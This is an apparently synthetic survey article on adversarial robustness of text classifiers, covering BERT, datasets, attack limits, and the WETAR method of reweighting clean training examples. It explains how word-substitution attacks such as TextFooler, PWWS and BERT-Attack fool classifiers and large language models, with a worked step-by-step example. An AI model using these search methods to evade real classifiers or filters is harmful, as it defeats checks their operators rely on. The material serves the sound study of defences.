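# Adversarial robustness of text classifiers through reweighting of clean training examples

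## Text classifiers, small word changes, and how resistance to them is counted

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "sports" or "business" for a news item. Classifiers built on neural networks label more than 90% of texts correctly on several standard datasets, but many change a correct answer when someone replaces a few words with near-synonyms. Adversarial robustness is how well a classifier keeps its correct answers when an attacker searches for such replacements.

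A clean example is an unaltered text from the dataset. An adversarial example is a text that an attacker has altered slightly, supposedly without changing its meaning, so that the classifier gets it wrong. A word-substitution attack searches for replacement words that change the classifier's answer. The usual defence includes adversarial examples, or something like them, in training. A smaller family of defences leaves the training texts unaltered and changes how much each one counts. Papers proposing these defences have reported large gains, some of which later work disputes.

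### From a text to a probability

Most of the experiments use a network called BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) trained it at Google on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, hiding 15% of the word pieces at random and having the network predict them. The smaller of their two versions has 110 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. To make a classifier from it, a developer adds one output layer and continues training on labelled texts, adjusting all the parameters. This is called fine-tuning, and it takes a few hours at most on a single graphics processor.

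The fine-tuned classifier splits a text into words and word pieces and looks up a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, for each. Twelve layers then mix information between the vectors, so that each comes to depend on the whole text. The software also puts a special marker in front of every text, and the marker's final vector serves as a summary. The output layer turns that summary into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

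$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. Dividing all the logits by a positive number, called the temperature, makes the probabilities more or less extreme but does not change the answer. Suppose a review gets a logit of 2.0 for "positive" and 0.5 for "negative", which gives "positive" a probability of 82%. A synonym has a different vector from the word it replaces, so swapping it in changes everything computed after it. If the logits move to 0.9 and 1.1, the probability of "positive" drops to 45% and the answer changes to "negative".

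BERT is old for this field, but its design is still in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) covers it among the options for making fast decisions without a large language model. Large language models are also vulnerable to small word changes. *CluCERT* (2025) opens with a case where a minimal synonym substitution reverses a large language model's judgement of sentiment.

Training needs a number that measures how wrong the classifier is. For training example $i$ with correct class $y_i$, the cross-entropy loss is $L_i = -\log p_{y_i}$. It is close to zero when the classifier gives the correct class nearly all the probability; for the review above it is 0.20 before the swap and 0.80 after it. Ordinary training lowers the average over all $N$ examples by gradient descent, that is, by many small changes to the parameters, each in the direction that reduces the loss on a small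 batch of texts:

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i$$

The weighted loss multiplies each example's loss by an example weight $w_i$ before adding the losses up:

$$J_w = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i L_i$$

Setting every $w_i$ to $1/N$ gives the ordinary loss, and setting one to zero removes that example from training. Reweighting methods choose the $w_i$ so that some clean examples influence the parameters more than others. *Flooding-X* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) applies flooding to BERT. Flooding keeps the weights equal but replaces $J$ with $|J-b|+b$, so that training pushes the loss back up whenever it falls below the flood level $b$.

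### The datasets

Six public datasets recur in this literature. Three (SST-2, QNLI and MRPC) belong to *GLUE* (2018), a collection of nine language-understanding tasks. The sizes and average lengths below come from *GLUE*, Liu and colleagues, and *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the TextFooler attack.

| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Training texts | Test texts | Average words |
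|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 67,000 | 1,800 | 19 |
| MR | The same, on a smaller set of film-review sentences | 9,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| AG News | Whether a news item concerns world affairs, sports, business or science and technology | 120,000 | 7,600 | 43 |
| IMDB | Whether a full-length film review is positive or negative | 25,000 | 25,000 | 215 |
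| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a given question | 105,000 | 5,400 | 37 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences from the news mean the same | 3,700 | 1,700 | 44 |

Length matters because every word is a place to attack. An IMDB review offers about ten times as many as an SST-2 sentence.

### What the attacker may do

The attacker acts at test time, after training has ended, and can alter only the text that goes into the classifier. Jin and colleagues assume what security researchers call a black-box setting: the attacker knows nothing of the network's architecture, parameters or training data, but may submit any text and read off the predicted class and its probability. Each such call is a query. Given a text $x$ with correct class $y$ and a classifier $f$, the attacker wants a text $x'$ such that

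$$f(x') \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Sim}(x, x') \geq \varepsilon$$

where $\mathrm{Sim}$ scores how close the two texts are in meaning and $\varepsilon$ is the lowest score allowed. In practice a second neural network, usually the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns each text into a vector, and $\mathrm{Sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between the two.

Attackers could also misspell words or rewrite whole sentences. *RTD-Guard* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks, focuses on word substitution because spell-checkers catch most typos and sentence-level rewrites rarely succeed. The number of possible substitutions grows exponentially with the length of the text. If ten words have five synonyms each, there are about 60 million possible versions. In practice, attackers therefore look for the words that most affect the classifier's output and replace those one at a time.

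Experimenters choose the limits on the attacker, and Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) set out to standardise them in *Searching for an Effective Defender*. Their benchmark requires a similarity of at least 0.84 and allows at most 50 candidate synonyms per word. The attacker may change up to 30% of the words in an AG News item but only 10% in an IMDB review, and may make at most 50 queries per word of text. For a typical 44-word news item, this allows 13 changed words and 2,200 queries.

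The weakest part of this threat model is the requirement to keep the meaning, since a similarity score is a poor substitute for a human reader. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, hired annotators to judge the output of three kinds of attack. The annotators accepted as valid only 25.5% of the texts with replacements chosen by a language model, 20.0% of those with dictionary synonyms and 31.5% of those with typos. One attack counted as successful had changed "I love the way" to "I hate the way" in a positive review. A classifier that labels the changed review negative is correct, but the experiment counts its answer as an error. Figures for accuracy under attack therefore mix real failures with texts whose correct label has changed.

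### Four measures

Li and colleagues report four numbers for each defence, and most later papers report the same ones. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of test texts it still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the attack turns into errors. The query count is the average number of calls the attacker makes to the model per text, and a higher count means the attack takes more work.

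One row of results shows how the first three fit together. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Text Classifiers by Learning to Reweight Clean Examples*, fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 without any defence and attacked it with TextFooler. Clean accuracy was 93.2% and accuracy under attack 5.6%. Of every 93.2 texts that the classifier had right, 5.6 survived, so the success rate is

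$$1 - \frac{5.6}{93.2} = 0.940$$

or 94.0%, which is the figure they print. The attacker needed 89.2 queries on average. Xu and colleagues define the success rate in words as successes divided by all texts attempted. The arithmetic works only if the attack skips the 6.8% of texts that the classifier already had wrong; dividing by all test texts would give 87.6%. In other papers the identity holds only roughly. Li and colleagues, for example, measure clean accuracy on the whole test set and the other three quantities on 1,000 texts drawn from it.

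Accuracy under attack is a worst-case score, because one successful rewrite is enough to count a text as misclassified. But it only measures resistance to one particular search, which may miss adversarial examples. Li and colleagues encountered this problem with SAFER, a defence that classifies many slightly altered copies of a text and combines the answers. Under TextFooler, SAFER classified 31.8% of AG News items correctly when they averaged the logits and 78.6% when they counted votes. Voting produced probabilities close to 0 or 1, which no longer showed which replacements brought the attack closer to success. This is called gradient masking, where the model gives the attacker's search no useful signal even though adversarial examples exist. The standard check is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

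Papers report widely different results even for the same model and the same named attack. The next table gives the accuracy of an undefended BERT under TextFooler in five papers, the last of which is *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2022).

| Accuracy of BERT under TextFooler (%) | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | – | 12.5 | 13.6 |
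| Li and colleagues | – | 19.1 | 10.3 |
| Xu and colleagues | 5.6 | 19.6 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | 10.8 | 20.5 | 24.5 |
| Zhu, Gu and colleagues | 32.8 | – | 30.7 |

On SST-2 the highest figure is nearly six times the lowest, partly because Zhu, Gu and colleagues let the attacker change only 15% of the words, or two words in a 17-word sentence. Attack limits cannot explain all the variation between papers, since on IMDB Li and colleagues set the same limits on changed words, similarity and synonyms as Zhu, Gu and colleagues but got 10.3% rather than 30.7%. A defence's gain is therefore meaningful only when measured against the undefended model in the same paper.

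### Adversarial training, the rival approach

Adversarial training means training on adversarial examples, or on perturbed word vectors, as well as on clean examples. In the simplest version, called augmentation, the defender attacks the training texts and adds the resulting adversarial examples, correctly labelled, to the training set. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, this raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 19.1% to 38.6%. But the defender has to guess which attack will come, and the added texts can lower accuracy on clean examples. Xu and colleagues saw clean accuracy on SST-2 drop from 93.2% to 89.5%.

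The other versions avoid words altogether. They add a small perturbation $\delta$ to the word vectors $X$ of a text, choosing it to raise the loss as much as possible, and then adjust the parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss at that worst point:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(X+\delta),y)\right]$$

The bound $\epsilon$ keeps the perturbed vectors close to the originals, on the assumption that the correct label stays the same there. Five methods of this kind serve again and again as baselines:

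- PGD (projected gradient descent) finds $\delta$ in several steps. Each step moves $\delta$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest and, if it has left the allowed region, pulls it back to the edge. The parameters change once, at the end.
- FreeLB, from Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, takes the same steps but collects the parameter gradient at each one and updates with the average, so that the model trains on every intermediate perturbation. Its inventors wanted better clean accuracy, not security.
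- FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' variant, which drops the bound $\epsilon$ and takes more steps.
- TAVAT works word by word: *TAVAT* (2020) stores a running perturbation for each vocabulary item as a starting point and limits the size of the change to each token separately.
- InfoBERT, from *InfoBERT* (2020), adds two terms to the loss. One suppresses noisy information from the input, and the other ties the representation of the whole text to those words whose contribution is stable.

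Robustness depends heavily on the size of the allowed region. When Li and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 1, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 21.8% to 45.2% for PGD and from 30.5% to 45.8% for FreeLB. This is probably because the vector of a real synonym often lies outside a very small region, so training inside that region does not prepare the model for the swap. Using more steps also improved robustness, but for FreeLB++ it declined again beyond about 30 steps.

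FreeLB++ was the strongest defence against TextFooler in that benchmark, with 51.5% on AG News. Xu and colleagues, several of whom also co-wrote the benchmark, later measured it at 32.0% on the same dataset. Their results for undefended BERT and their augmented model were both within three points of the earlier figures, so a uniformly harsher attack does not explain the drop. Whether another defence beats FreeLB++ depends heavily on which of the two results it is compared with.

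All of these methods require extra computation. An ordinary update takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and PGD with $K$ steps needs $K$ such passes just to build the perturbation. Liu and colleagues timed one pass over the SST-2 training set, with five steps for each adversarial method. Ordinary fine-tuning took 260 seconds, Flooding 272, TAVAT 967, FreeLB 1,041, PGD 1,305 and InfoBERT 2,174. On the long IMDB reviews, InfoBERT took 19,279 seconds against 1,059 for fine-tuning, about 18 times as long. For augmentation, attacking every SST-2 training sentence once takes around six million calls to the classifier, at 89 queries per text. Computation still affects which methods people use. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on logical reasoning, trained its smaller model with FreeLB but dropped the method for a larger one, because a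 consistency penalty that needed less computation had given the same score.

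## TextFooler and its successors: how changing a few words fools a classifier

Most accuracy figures in this literature measure performance against TextFooler, an attack that Jin and colleagues released in 2019. It ranks the words of a text by their influence on the classifier's prediction, then replaces them one at a time with near-synonyms until the prediction changes.

### The search, step by step

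To rank the words, TextFooler deletes each one in turn and submits the shortened text. If $p_y(x)$ is the probability of the correct class $y$ for the text $x$, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$, the importance of that word is

$$I_i = p_y(x) - p_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

If the deletion alone changes the answer to another class, the score also includes the rise in that class's probability. TextFooler then drops words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it repeats four steps:

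1. List up to 50 words whose vectors are closest to that of the original word, leaving out any with a cosine similarity below 0.7. These vectors do not come from the classifier. They belong to a separate set ("counter-fitted" vectors), whose makers pulled synonyms together and pushed antonyms apart.
2. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the text and discard it if the Universal Sentence Encoder gives the new text too low a similarity score.
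4. Submit the surviving texts to the classifier. If any of them changes the answer, keep the one closest in meaning to the original and stop. Otherwise, keep the replacement that leaves the correct class with the lowest probability, and go on to the next word.

The search is greedy, so it never revises an earlier replacement. If it runs out of words to try, the attack fails.

Take an invented review, "A charming story with a brilliant cast and a gentle ending", which a classifier labels positive with a probability of 94%. Deleting "brilliant" lowers this to 71%, deleting "charming" to 78% and deleting "gentle" to 88%. No other deletion costs more than two points. TextFooler therefore attacks the three adjectives in that order:

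| Word attacked | Probability of "positive" with each candidate | Replacement kept | Probability now |
|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | splendid 91%, dazzling 86%, ingenious 74% | ingenious | 74% |
| charming | delightful 73%, lovely 70%, quaint 55% | quaint | 55% |
| gentle | tender 52%, soft 46%, mild 38% | soft | 46% |

The noun "brilliance" fails the part-of-speech check and "shiny" fails the similarity check, so TextFooler does not query the classifier with either. In the last row, both "soft" and "mild" change the classifier's answer. TextFooler chooses "soft" because it keeps the sentence closer to the original, even though "mild" lowers the probability further. The classifier labels the resulting sentence, "A quaint story with a ingenious cast and a soft ending", negative. The error in "a ingenious" remains because TextFooler replaces single words without adjusting the words around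 them. The search took 21 queries: one for the original, eleven for the deletions and nine for the candidates.

The first two swaps didn't change the classifier's answer, but they lowered its probability from 94% to 74% and then to 55%. These drops were the only evidence that the swaps helped. Gradient masking removes this signal. If the classifier had returned 100% for every variant, the search would have had no drops to guide it.

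### Accuracy drops in 2019

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset. The table gives their results for BERT, including those on two datasets of longer texts: Yelp customer reviews and a collection of real and fake news articles.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0 | 11.5 | 16.7 | 166 |
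| AG News | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0 | 357 |
| Yelp | 97.0 | 6.6 | 13.9 | 827 |
| IMDB | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 1,134 |
| Fake news | 97.8 | 19.3 | 11.7 | 4,403 |

Older networks did worse. A convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB fell from 89.2% to 0.0% after changes to 3.5% of the words. In the fake-news tests, the attack easily made real articles look fake to the classifier but rarely made fake ones look real.

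### PWWS, BERT-Attack and TextBugger

PWWS is slightly older than TextFooler. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, took synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary that groups English words by sense. The attack first finds the best synonym for every word in the text, and then applies these replacements in descending order of

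$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}} \, \Delta P_i$$

Here $\Delta P_i$ is the drop in the correct class's probability caused by the best synonym for word $i$, and $S_i$ is the drop caused by replacing the word with an unknown-word marker. If $S_i$ lies between 0 and 1, the first factor differs between words by at most 2.7 times, so $\Delta P_i$ mostly determines the order. PWWS also replaces the name of a person or place with the most frequent name of the same type that does not occur in texts of the correct class. This introduces a word linked to the wrong answer. By changing 3.8% of the words, PWWS cut a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB from 86.6% to 5.5%. On AG News, accuracy fell only from 90.6% to 56.7%.

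*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses one copy of BERT to attack another. It ranks words by hiding them instead of deleting them, and takes replacements from the original BERT's predictions of which words fit each position. It leaves the word visible during these predictions, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT might equally well suggest "dog". A single pass through BERT supplies candidates for the whole text, and they fit the context better than a fixed list of neighbours. But BERT does not separate synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms. On IMDB, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 11.4%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler, and needed 454 queries instead of 1,134.

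*TextBugger* (2018) combines word swaps with deliberate misspellings, which turn a familiar word into one outside the classifier's vocabulary. One version uses the classifier's gradients, and another needs only its outputs. The attack also fooled commercial text-analysis services from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon, in some cases with texts built offline against a different model.

Many later experiments run these attacks through TextAttack, an open-source toolkit that builds every attack from four interchangeable parts: a goal, a set of constraints, a transformation that proposes replacements, and a search method. This shared structure makes attacks easier to compare, but the toolkit's version of an attack can differ from the original. Its PWWS recipe, for example, uses WordNet to replace words but, unlike the original, does not replace names.

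### Why the classifiers are brittle

Researchers have offered several explanations for this brittleness. Reweighting, which changes how much each clean example counts, can help with only some of the possible causes.

One explanation is that there are too many possible substitutions for any training set to cover more than a tiny part of them, so even an accurate classifier may fail on some. Failures are easy to find in long texts. When Ren and colleagues substituted random WordNet synonyms, without any ranking, the convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB fell from 86.6% to 45.4%. However, a more thorough search adds little. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) ran TextFooler's greedy search and a genetic search under identical constraints against BERT on MR. The genetic search made about 40 times as many queries but raised the success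 rate only from 91.1% to 95.0%. Under much stricter constraints, the two searches succeeded on 10.6% and 12.0% of texts. The limits on acceptable replacements mattered far more than the number of combinations the attacker tried.

Another explanation is that the classifier relies on a few words strongly linked to the label. Jin and colleagues tested this by replacing randomly chosen words instead of the top-ranked ones, while changing the same share of each text. BERT then kept 68.3% accuracy on MR instead of 11.5%, and 80.8% on AG News instead of 12.5%. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) reports that 67% of the words TextFooler replaced on AG News were relatively more frequent in the correct class than in any other, compared with about 25% expected by chance for four classes of equal size. Human readers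 also judge a review by words like "riveting", so the classifier's fault is that it doesn't treat a synonym of "riveting" the same way.

Synonym swaps may fool a classifier partly because the synonyms are rare in its training data. In Hauser and colleagues' counts, the median word that TextFooler removed from AG News occurred 736 times in the training set, and the median replacement only 18 times. On Yelp the figures were 4,240 and 19. About 25% of the replacements on AG News were most frequent in the correct class, as would be expected by chance. This suggests that TextFooler mostly replaces informative words with uninformative ones, rather than with words that point to a wrong class. For PWWS the share was 16%, so its replacements leaned towards other classes. Rarity cannot fully explain why word substitutions work, since BERT-Attack's replacements on AG News were fairly common, with a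 median of 344 occurrences.

A third explanation is that synonyms may lie so far apart in the classifier's vector space that swapping one for another moves the text across a class boundary. Most of the evidence comes from defences based on this idea. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) gives each cluster of synonyms a shared vector. According to Hauser and colleagues, this works well but reduces what the network can express. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) trains on mixtures of a word's vector and those of its synonyms, and reports that this is more effective than training on random synonym swaps. These results fit the explanation but do not prove it, because swapping two words that share a vector has no effect, whatever made the swap harmful before.

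The most relevant explanation for reweighting is that the classifier overfits to a biased training sample. Some words appear with a label more often in the sample than in the language at large, and the classifier learns these spurious associations. In support, Hauser and colleagues showed that more varied training texts improve robustness, even when no attack is run to produce them. They replaced important words in the training texts with random neighbours and added the altered copies to the training set. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 52% on AG News and from 90% to 30% on Yelp, while clean accuracy barely changed. But this method brought new words into training. Reweighting can reduce the classifier's dependence on a common word, but it cannot add a synonym that is missing from the sample.

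Two of Jin and colleagues' results also weaken the case for sample bias. First, more data of the same kind did not protect BERT, which kept 6.6% accuracy on Yelp after training on 560,000 reviews and 11.5% on MR after training on 9,000 sentences. The comparison is imperfect because Yelp reviews are longer and offer more words to attack, and a large sample can still be biased. Second, BERT correctly classified 87.9% of the IMDB reviews that had fooled a recurrent network. If the training sample were the main cause of the weakness, texts that fool one network should often fool another trained on the same sample. TextFooler limits transfer whatever the cause, because it stops as soon as the answer changes and so leaves its texts only just beyond one network's decision boundary. Even so, much of the weakness seems specific to the individual network.

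### Whether the altered texts are valid

All of these figures depend on the assumption that the altered texts keep their original label. Jin and colleagues had two native speakers check 100 altered sentences from MR. Human labels for the original and altered sentences agreed in 92% of cases, and the altered sentences scored 0.91 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1.

Morris and colleagues suspected that the question was too easy, because people may call two texts "similar" when they differ in only a few words. They instead asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of an earlier genetic attack 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). Half of TextFooler's texts also had more errors than the originals, according to a grammar checker. In one review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic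 ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

Hauser and colleagues went further and estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks are invalid. They showed crowdworkers 100 individual swaps per attack, each with a few words of context, and asked whether the change preserved the meaning. On a seven-point scale where 5 means "somewhat agree", the average rating was above 5 for 24% of TextFooler's swaps, 13% of those by PWWS and 7% of those by BERT-Attack. For BAE, another attack that takes its replacements from BERT, it was 3%. Since one bad swap spoils a text, they estimated the share of valid texts as

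$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_{i} p(i)\, q^{\,i}$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of attacks that change $i$ words and $q$ is the share of acceptable swaps. With $q = 0.24$, a text with one changed word is valid 24% of the time, with two 6% and with three 1%. The total came to about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE.

This formula assumes that acceptable swaps are spread evenly over the texts. If they cluster in certain texts, more texts are valid than the formula predicts. Hauser and colleagues argue that it still overestimates the number of valid texts, because readers become stricter as changes accumulate. Annotators hired by Chen, Gao and colleagues judged whole texts directly and accepted 20% of those with dictionary synonyms, which is less extreme than the formula's estimate but still means that most of the altered texts fail.

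The first problem is the lists of candidate words. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined 26,600 swaps that PWWS made in AG News items. Only 20% used a synonym for the right sense of the word. Another 75% used a synonym for a different sense, as when "urge" replaces "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". Of a word's 30 nearest neighbours in the vectors that TextFooler uses, on average about one was a WordNet synonym in any sense, and 27 were neither synonyms, antonyms nor other forms of the word. WordNet lists fewer synonyms than most readers would accept, but these candidate lists clearly contain many unrelated words.

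The filters that should remove such words are also weaker than they look. Morris et al. and Hauser et al. both give TextFooler's minimum word similarity as 0.5, while the original paper gives 0.7. TextFooler also compares each new version of a text with the previous version rather than the original, so the meaning can drift a little at every step. When Hauser et al. compared every version with the original and kept the same thresholds, the success rate dropped from 85% to 25% on AG News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp.

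There are two good replies to the objection. First, a text can lose some of its meaning and still keep its label, and the classifier only has to get the label right. Li, Ma and colleagues asked three people to classify 100 original and 100 altered IMDB reviews. Their majority vote was right on 91% of the originals and 85% of the altered reviews, while BERT's accuracy under the same attack was 11.4%. That gap is too large to come only from damage to the texts. The objection is stronger for pairs of sentences, where the task is to decide whether one follows from the other, because human accuracy fell from 90% to 70%.

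Some attacks succeed even under strict rules. Morris and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and rejected any replacement that introduced a grammatical error. Human ratings rose to about 4, and the success rate against BERT across five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. One of the surviving attacks turned a negative review positive by changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." Hauser and colleagues point out that these thresholds also reject swaps that people accept, so the true rate of valid attacks may be somewhat higher.

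BERT is therefore much less vulnerable than the 2019 figures suggest, though it is still vulnerable. Some of a defence's gain against ordinary TextFooler may come from the classifier keeping its original prediction when the word changes have altered the text's meaning, which is not useful robustness.

### Newer attacks and large language models

Recent attacks have changed the search method more than the underlying idea. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) present GAversary, a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of altered texts, each stored as a list of positions and replacement words. It favours texts that bring the classifier closer to an error, randomly combines the replacements from two parent texts, and adds new replacements that fit the surrounding words. Unlike a greedy search, it can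 drop a replacement that no longer helps.

On MR, GAversary cut BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE cut it to 36.5%. GAversary changed 21% of the words, compared with 14% for BAE, and it has no similarity or part-of-speech filter. Some of its replacements are poor, such as "per" for "the". In 2019, TextFooler had already cut a separately trained BERT's accuracy to 11.5% on the same dataset by changing 17% of the words, so raw success rates have not obviously improved since then.

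The same kinds of attack work outside English. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) tested five Bangla classifiers. BAE had a success rate of 54.2%, and BAE and TextFooler were more effective than three new attacks designed to preserve meaning more carefully.

Label-only attacks are a bigger change for the evaluation of defences because they use only the predicted class, so extreme probabilities cannot interfere with them. They also cannot follow small drops in confidence, so they need another way to measure progress. A common method replaces enough words at once to change the prediction, then undoes as many replacements as possible while keeping the prediction wrong. Other methods record which edits changed the label before, or estimate word importance from a simpler model.

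In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) ran three label-only attacks in sequence, each starting again from the original text if the previous one failed. They chose the sequence using 100 sentences from MR and kept it for all their experiments. The attacker could change at most 10% of the words, had to keep the similarity to the original text at 0.9 or higher, and could make up to 1,000 queries. The target models included DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and Qwen2.5, an open-weight large language model from 2024, which they tested both fine-tuned and zero-shot (without any training on the labelled examples). The Yahoo dataset consists of questions to be sorted into ten topics.

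| Attack success rate (%) | SST-2 | AG News | Yahoo | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 44.8 | 36.8 | 61.2 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 42.0 | 41.2 | 56.5 | 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | 48.7 | 60.4 | 51.5 | 40.1 |

The large language model, Qwen2.5, was not clearly more robust than DistilBERT. The zero-shot version had no task-specific training examples to overfit to, yet the attack succeeded on 40% to 60% of the texts the model had classified correctly. Fine-tuning lowered the attack's success rate by 19 points on AG News and raised it by 24 points on Yelp. A classifier can therefore be brittle without overfitting to labelled examples, though overfitting may add to the problem.

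Measured robustness depended heavily on the choice of attack. Under the same limits, individual attacks on zero-shot Qwen2.5 succeeded on between 10.7% and 53.6% of AG News texts. LimeAttack had the highest success rate, but after fine-tuning it succeeded on only 15.7% of texts, while HQAAttack succeeded on 40.4%. An evaluation that used only one of these attacks could have concluded that fine-tuning made the model much more robust or much less robust.

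These figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, because Chen, Xiao and Liang ran their experiments on a single consumer graphics card, which limits the size of the model. They also did not ask people to judge the altered texts. One text that passed the similarity filter begins "warmly found in its ability to spoof both black and white stereotypes".

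## WETAR: learning a weight for each clean training example

If a classifier is brittle partly because it overfits to a biased sample, reweighting the examples might correct the bias, but choosing the weights is hard. Xu and colleagues proposed WETAR ("Weighting Examples Towards Adversarial Robustness"), which computes new weights for every batch of training texts. An example gets a large weight if learning from it would also lower the classifier's loss on a separate validation set, which in the standard version contains adversarial examples.

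### A method for wrong labels and rare classes

The idea came from image recognition and was not originally meant to defend against attacks. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, wanted to train networks on data with wrong labels or very unequal classes. Many earlier methods based an example's weight on its loss, but these two problems call for opposite rules. An example with a high loss may have a wrong label, in which case it should count less, or it may belong to a rare class, in which case it should count more.

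Ren and colleagues settled the conflict with a small validation set that has correct labels and balanced classes. They defined the best weights as those that give the lowest loss on this set after training. In one experiment, they trained a network to tell handwritten fours from nines, with 200 nines for every four. With only ten validation images, the error rate rose by about 2%, while the rival methods did far worse.

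In another experiment, they gave random wrong labels to 40% of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary training reached a test accuracy of 68.0%, and their method reached 86.9% using 1,000 correctly labelled images. Training on those 1,000 images alone gave 46.6%, so the images were much more useful for choosing among the noisy examples than as training data.

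### How the weights are calculated

Let $\theta$ stand for the network's parameters, $L_i(\theta)$ for the loss on training example $i$ and $L^v_j(\theta)$ for the loss on validation example $j$. With $N$ training and $M$ validation examples, the aim is to solve two problems, one inside the other:

$$\theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i L_i(\theta), \qquad w^* = \arg\min_{w \ge 0} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} L^v_j(\theta^*(w))$$

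The first problem is to train a classifier with a given set of weights, and the second is to find the weights whose trained classifier has the lowest validation loss. An exact solution would require a complete training run for every set of weights tried, and SST-2 alone has about 60,000 training examples, each with its own weight. Ren and colleagues therefore use an approximation that needs much less computation. At each training step, they estimate whether the validation loss would fall if a particular example counted slightly more in the next update.

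The software draws a batch of $n$ training examples and a batch of $m$ validation examples. It gives each training example a provisional weight $\epsilon_i$ and defines a trial update with learning rate $\tau$:

$$\theta'(\epsilon) = \theta_t - \tau \sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i \nabla L_i(\theta_t)$$

Let $V(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} L^v_j(\theta)$ be the average loss on the validation batch. By the chain rule, the effect of $\epsilon_i$ on this loss after the trial update is

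$$\frac{\partial V(\theta'(\epsilon))}{\partial \epsilon_i} = \nabla V(\theta'(\epsilon))^\top \frac{\partial \theta'(\epsilon)}{\partial \epsilon_i} = -\tau \, \nabla V(\theta'(\epsilon))^\top \nabla L_i(\theta_t)$$

The software evaluates this at $\epsilon = 0$. At that point the trial update leaves the parameters where they were, so $\theta'(0) = \theta_t$ and

$$\left.\frac{\partial V}{\partial \epsilon_i}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -\tau a_i, \qquad a_i = \nabla V(\theta_t)^\top \nabla L_i(\theta_t)$$

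The number $a_i$ is the dot product of the validation gradient and the example's own gradient. If it is positive, a small step that lowers the loss on this example also lowers the validation loss. If it is negative, the same step raises the validation loss. WETAR sets negative values to zero and scales the rest so that they add up to one:

$$\tilde{w}_i = \max(\tau a_i, 0), \qquad w_i = \frac{\tilde{w}_i}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \tilde{w}_k}$$

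The learning rate cancels out, so each weight is proportional to the positive part of the dot product. If no dot product in the batch is positive, every weight is zero. The software then discards the trial update and makes the real one from the same starting point:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \tau \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \nabla L_i(\theta_t)$$

Clipping at zero prevents negative weights, which would increase the loss on some examples and can make training unstable. Scaling keeps the total weight the same as in ordinary training, where each of the $n$ examples has weight $1/n$.

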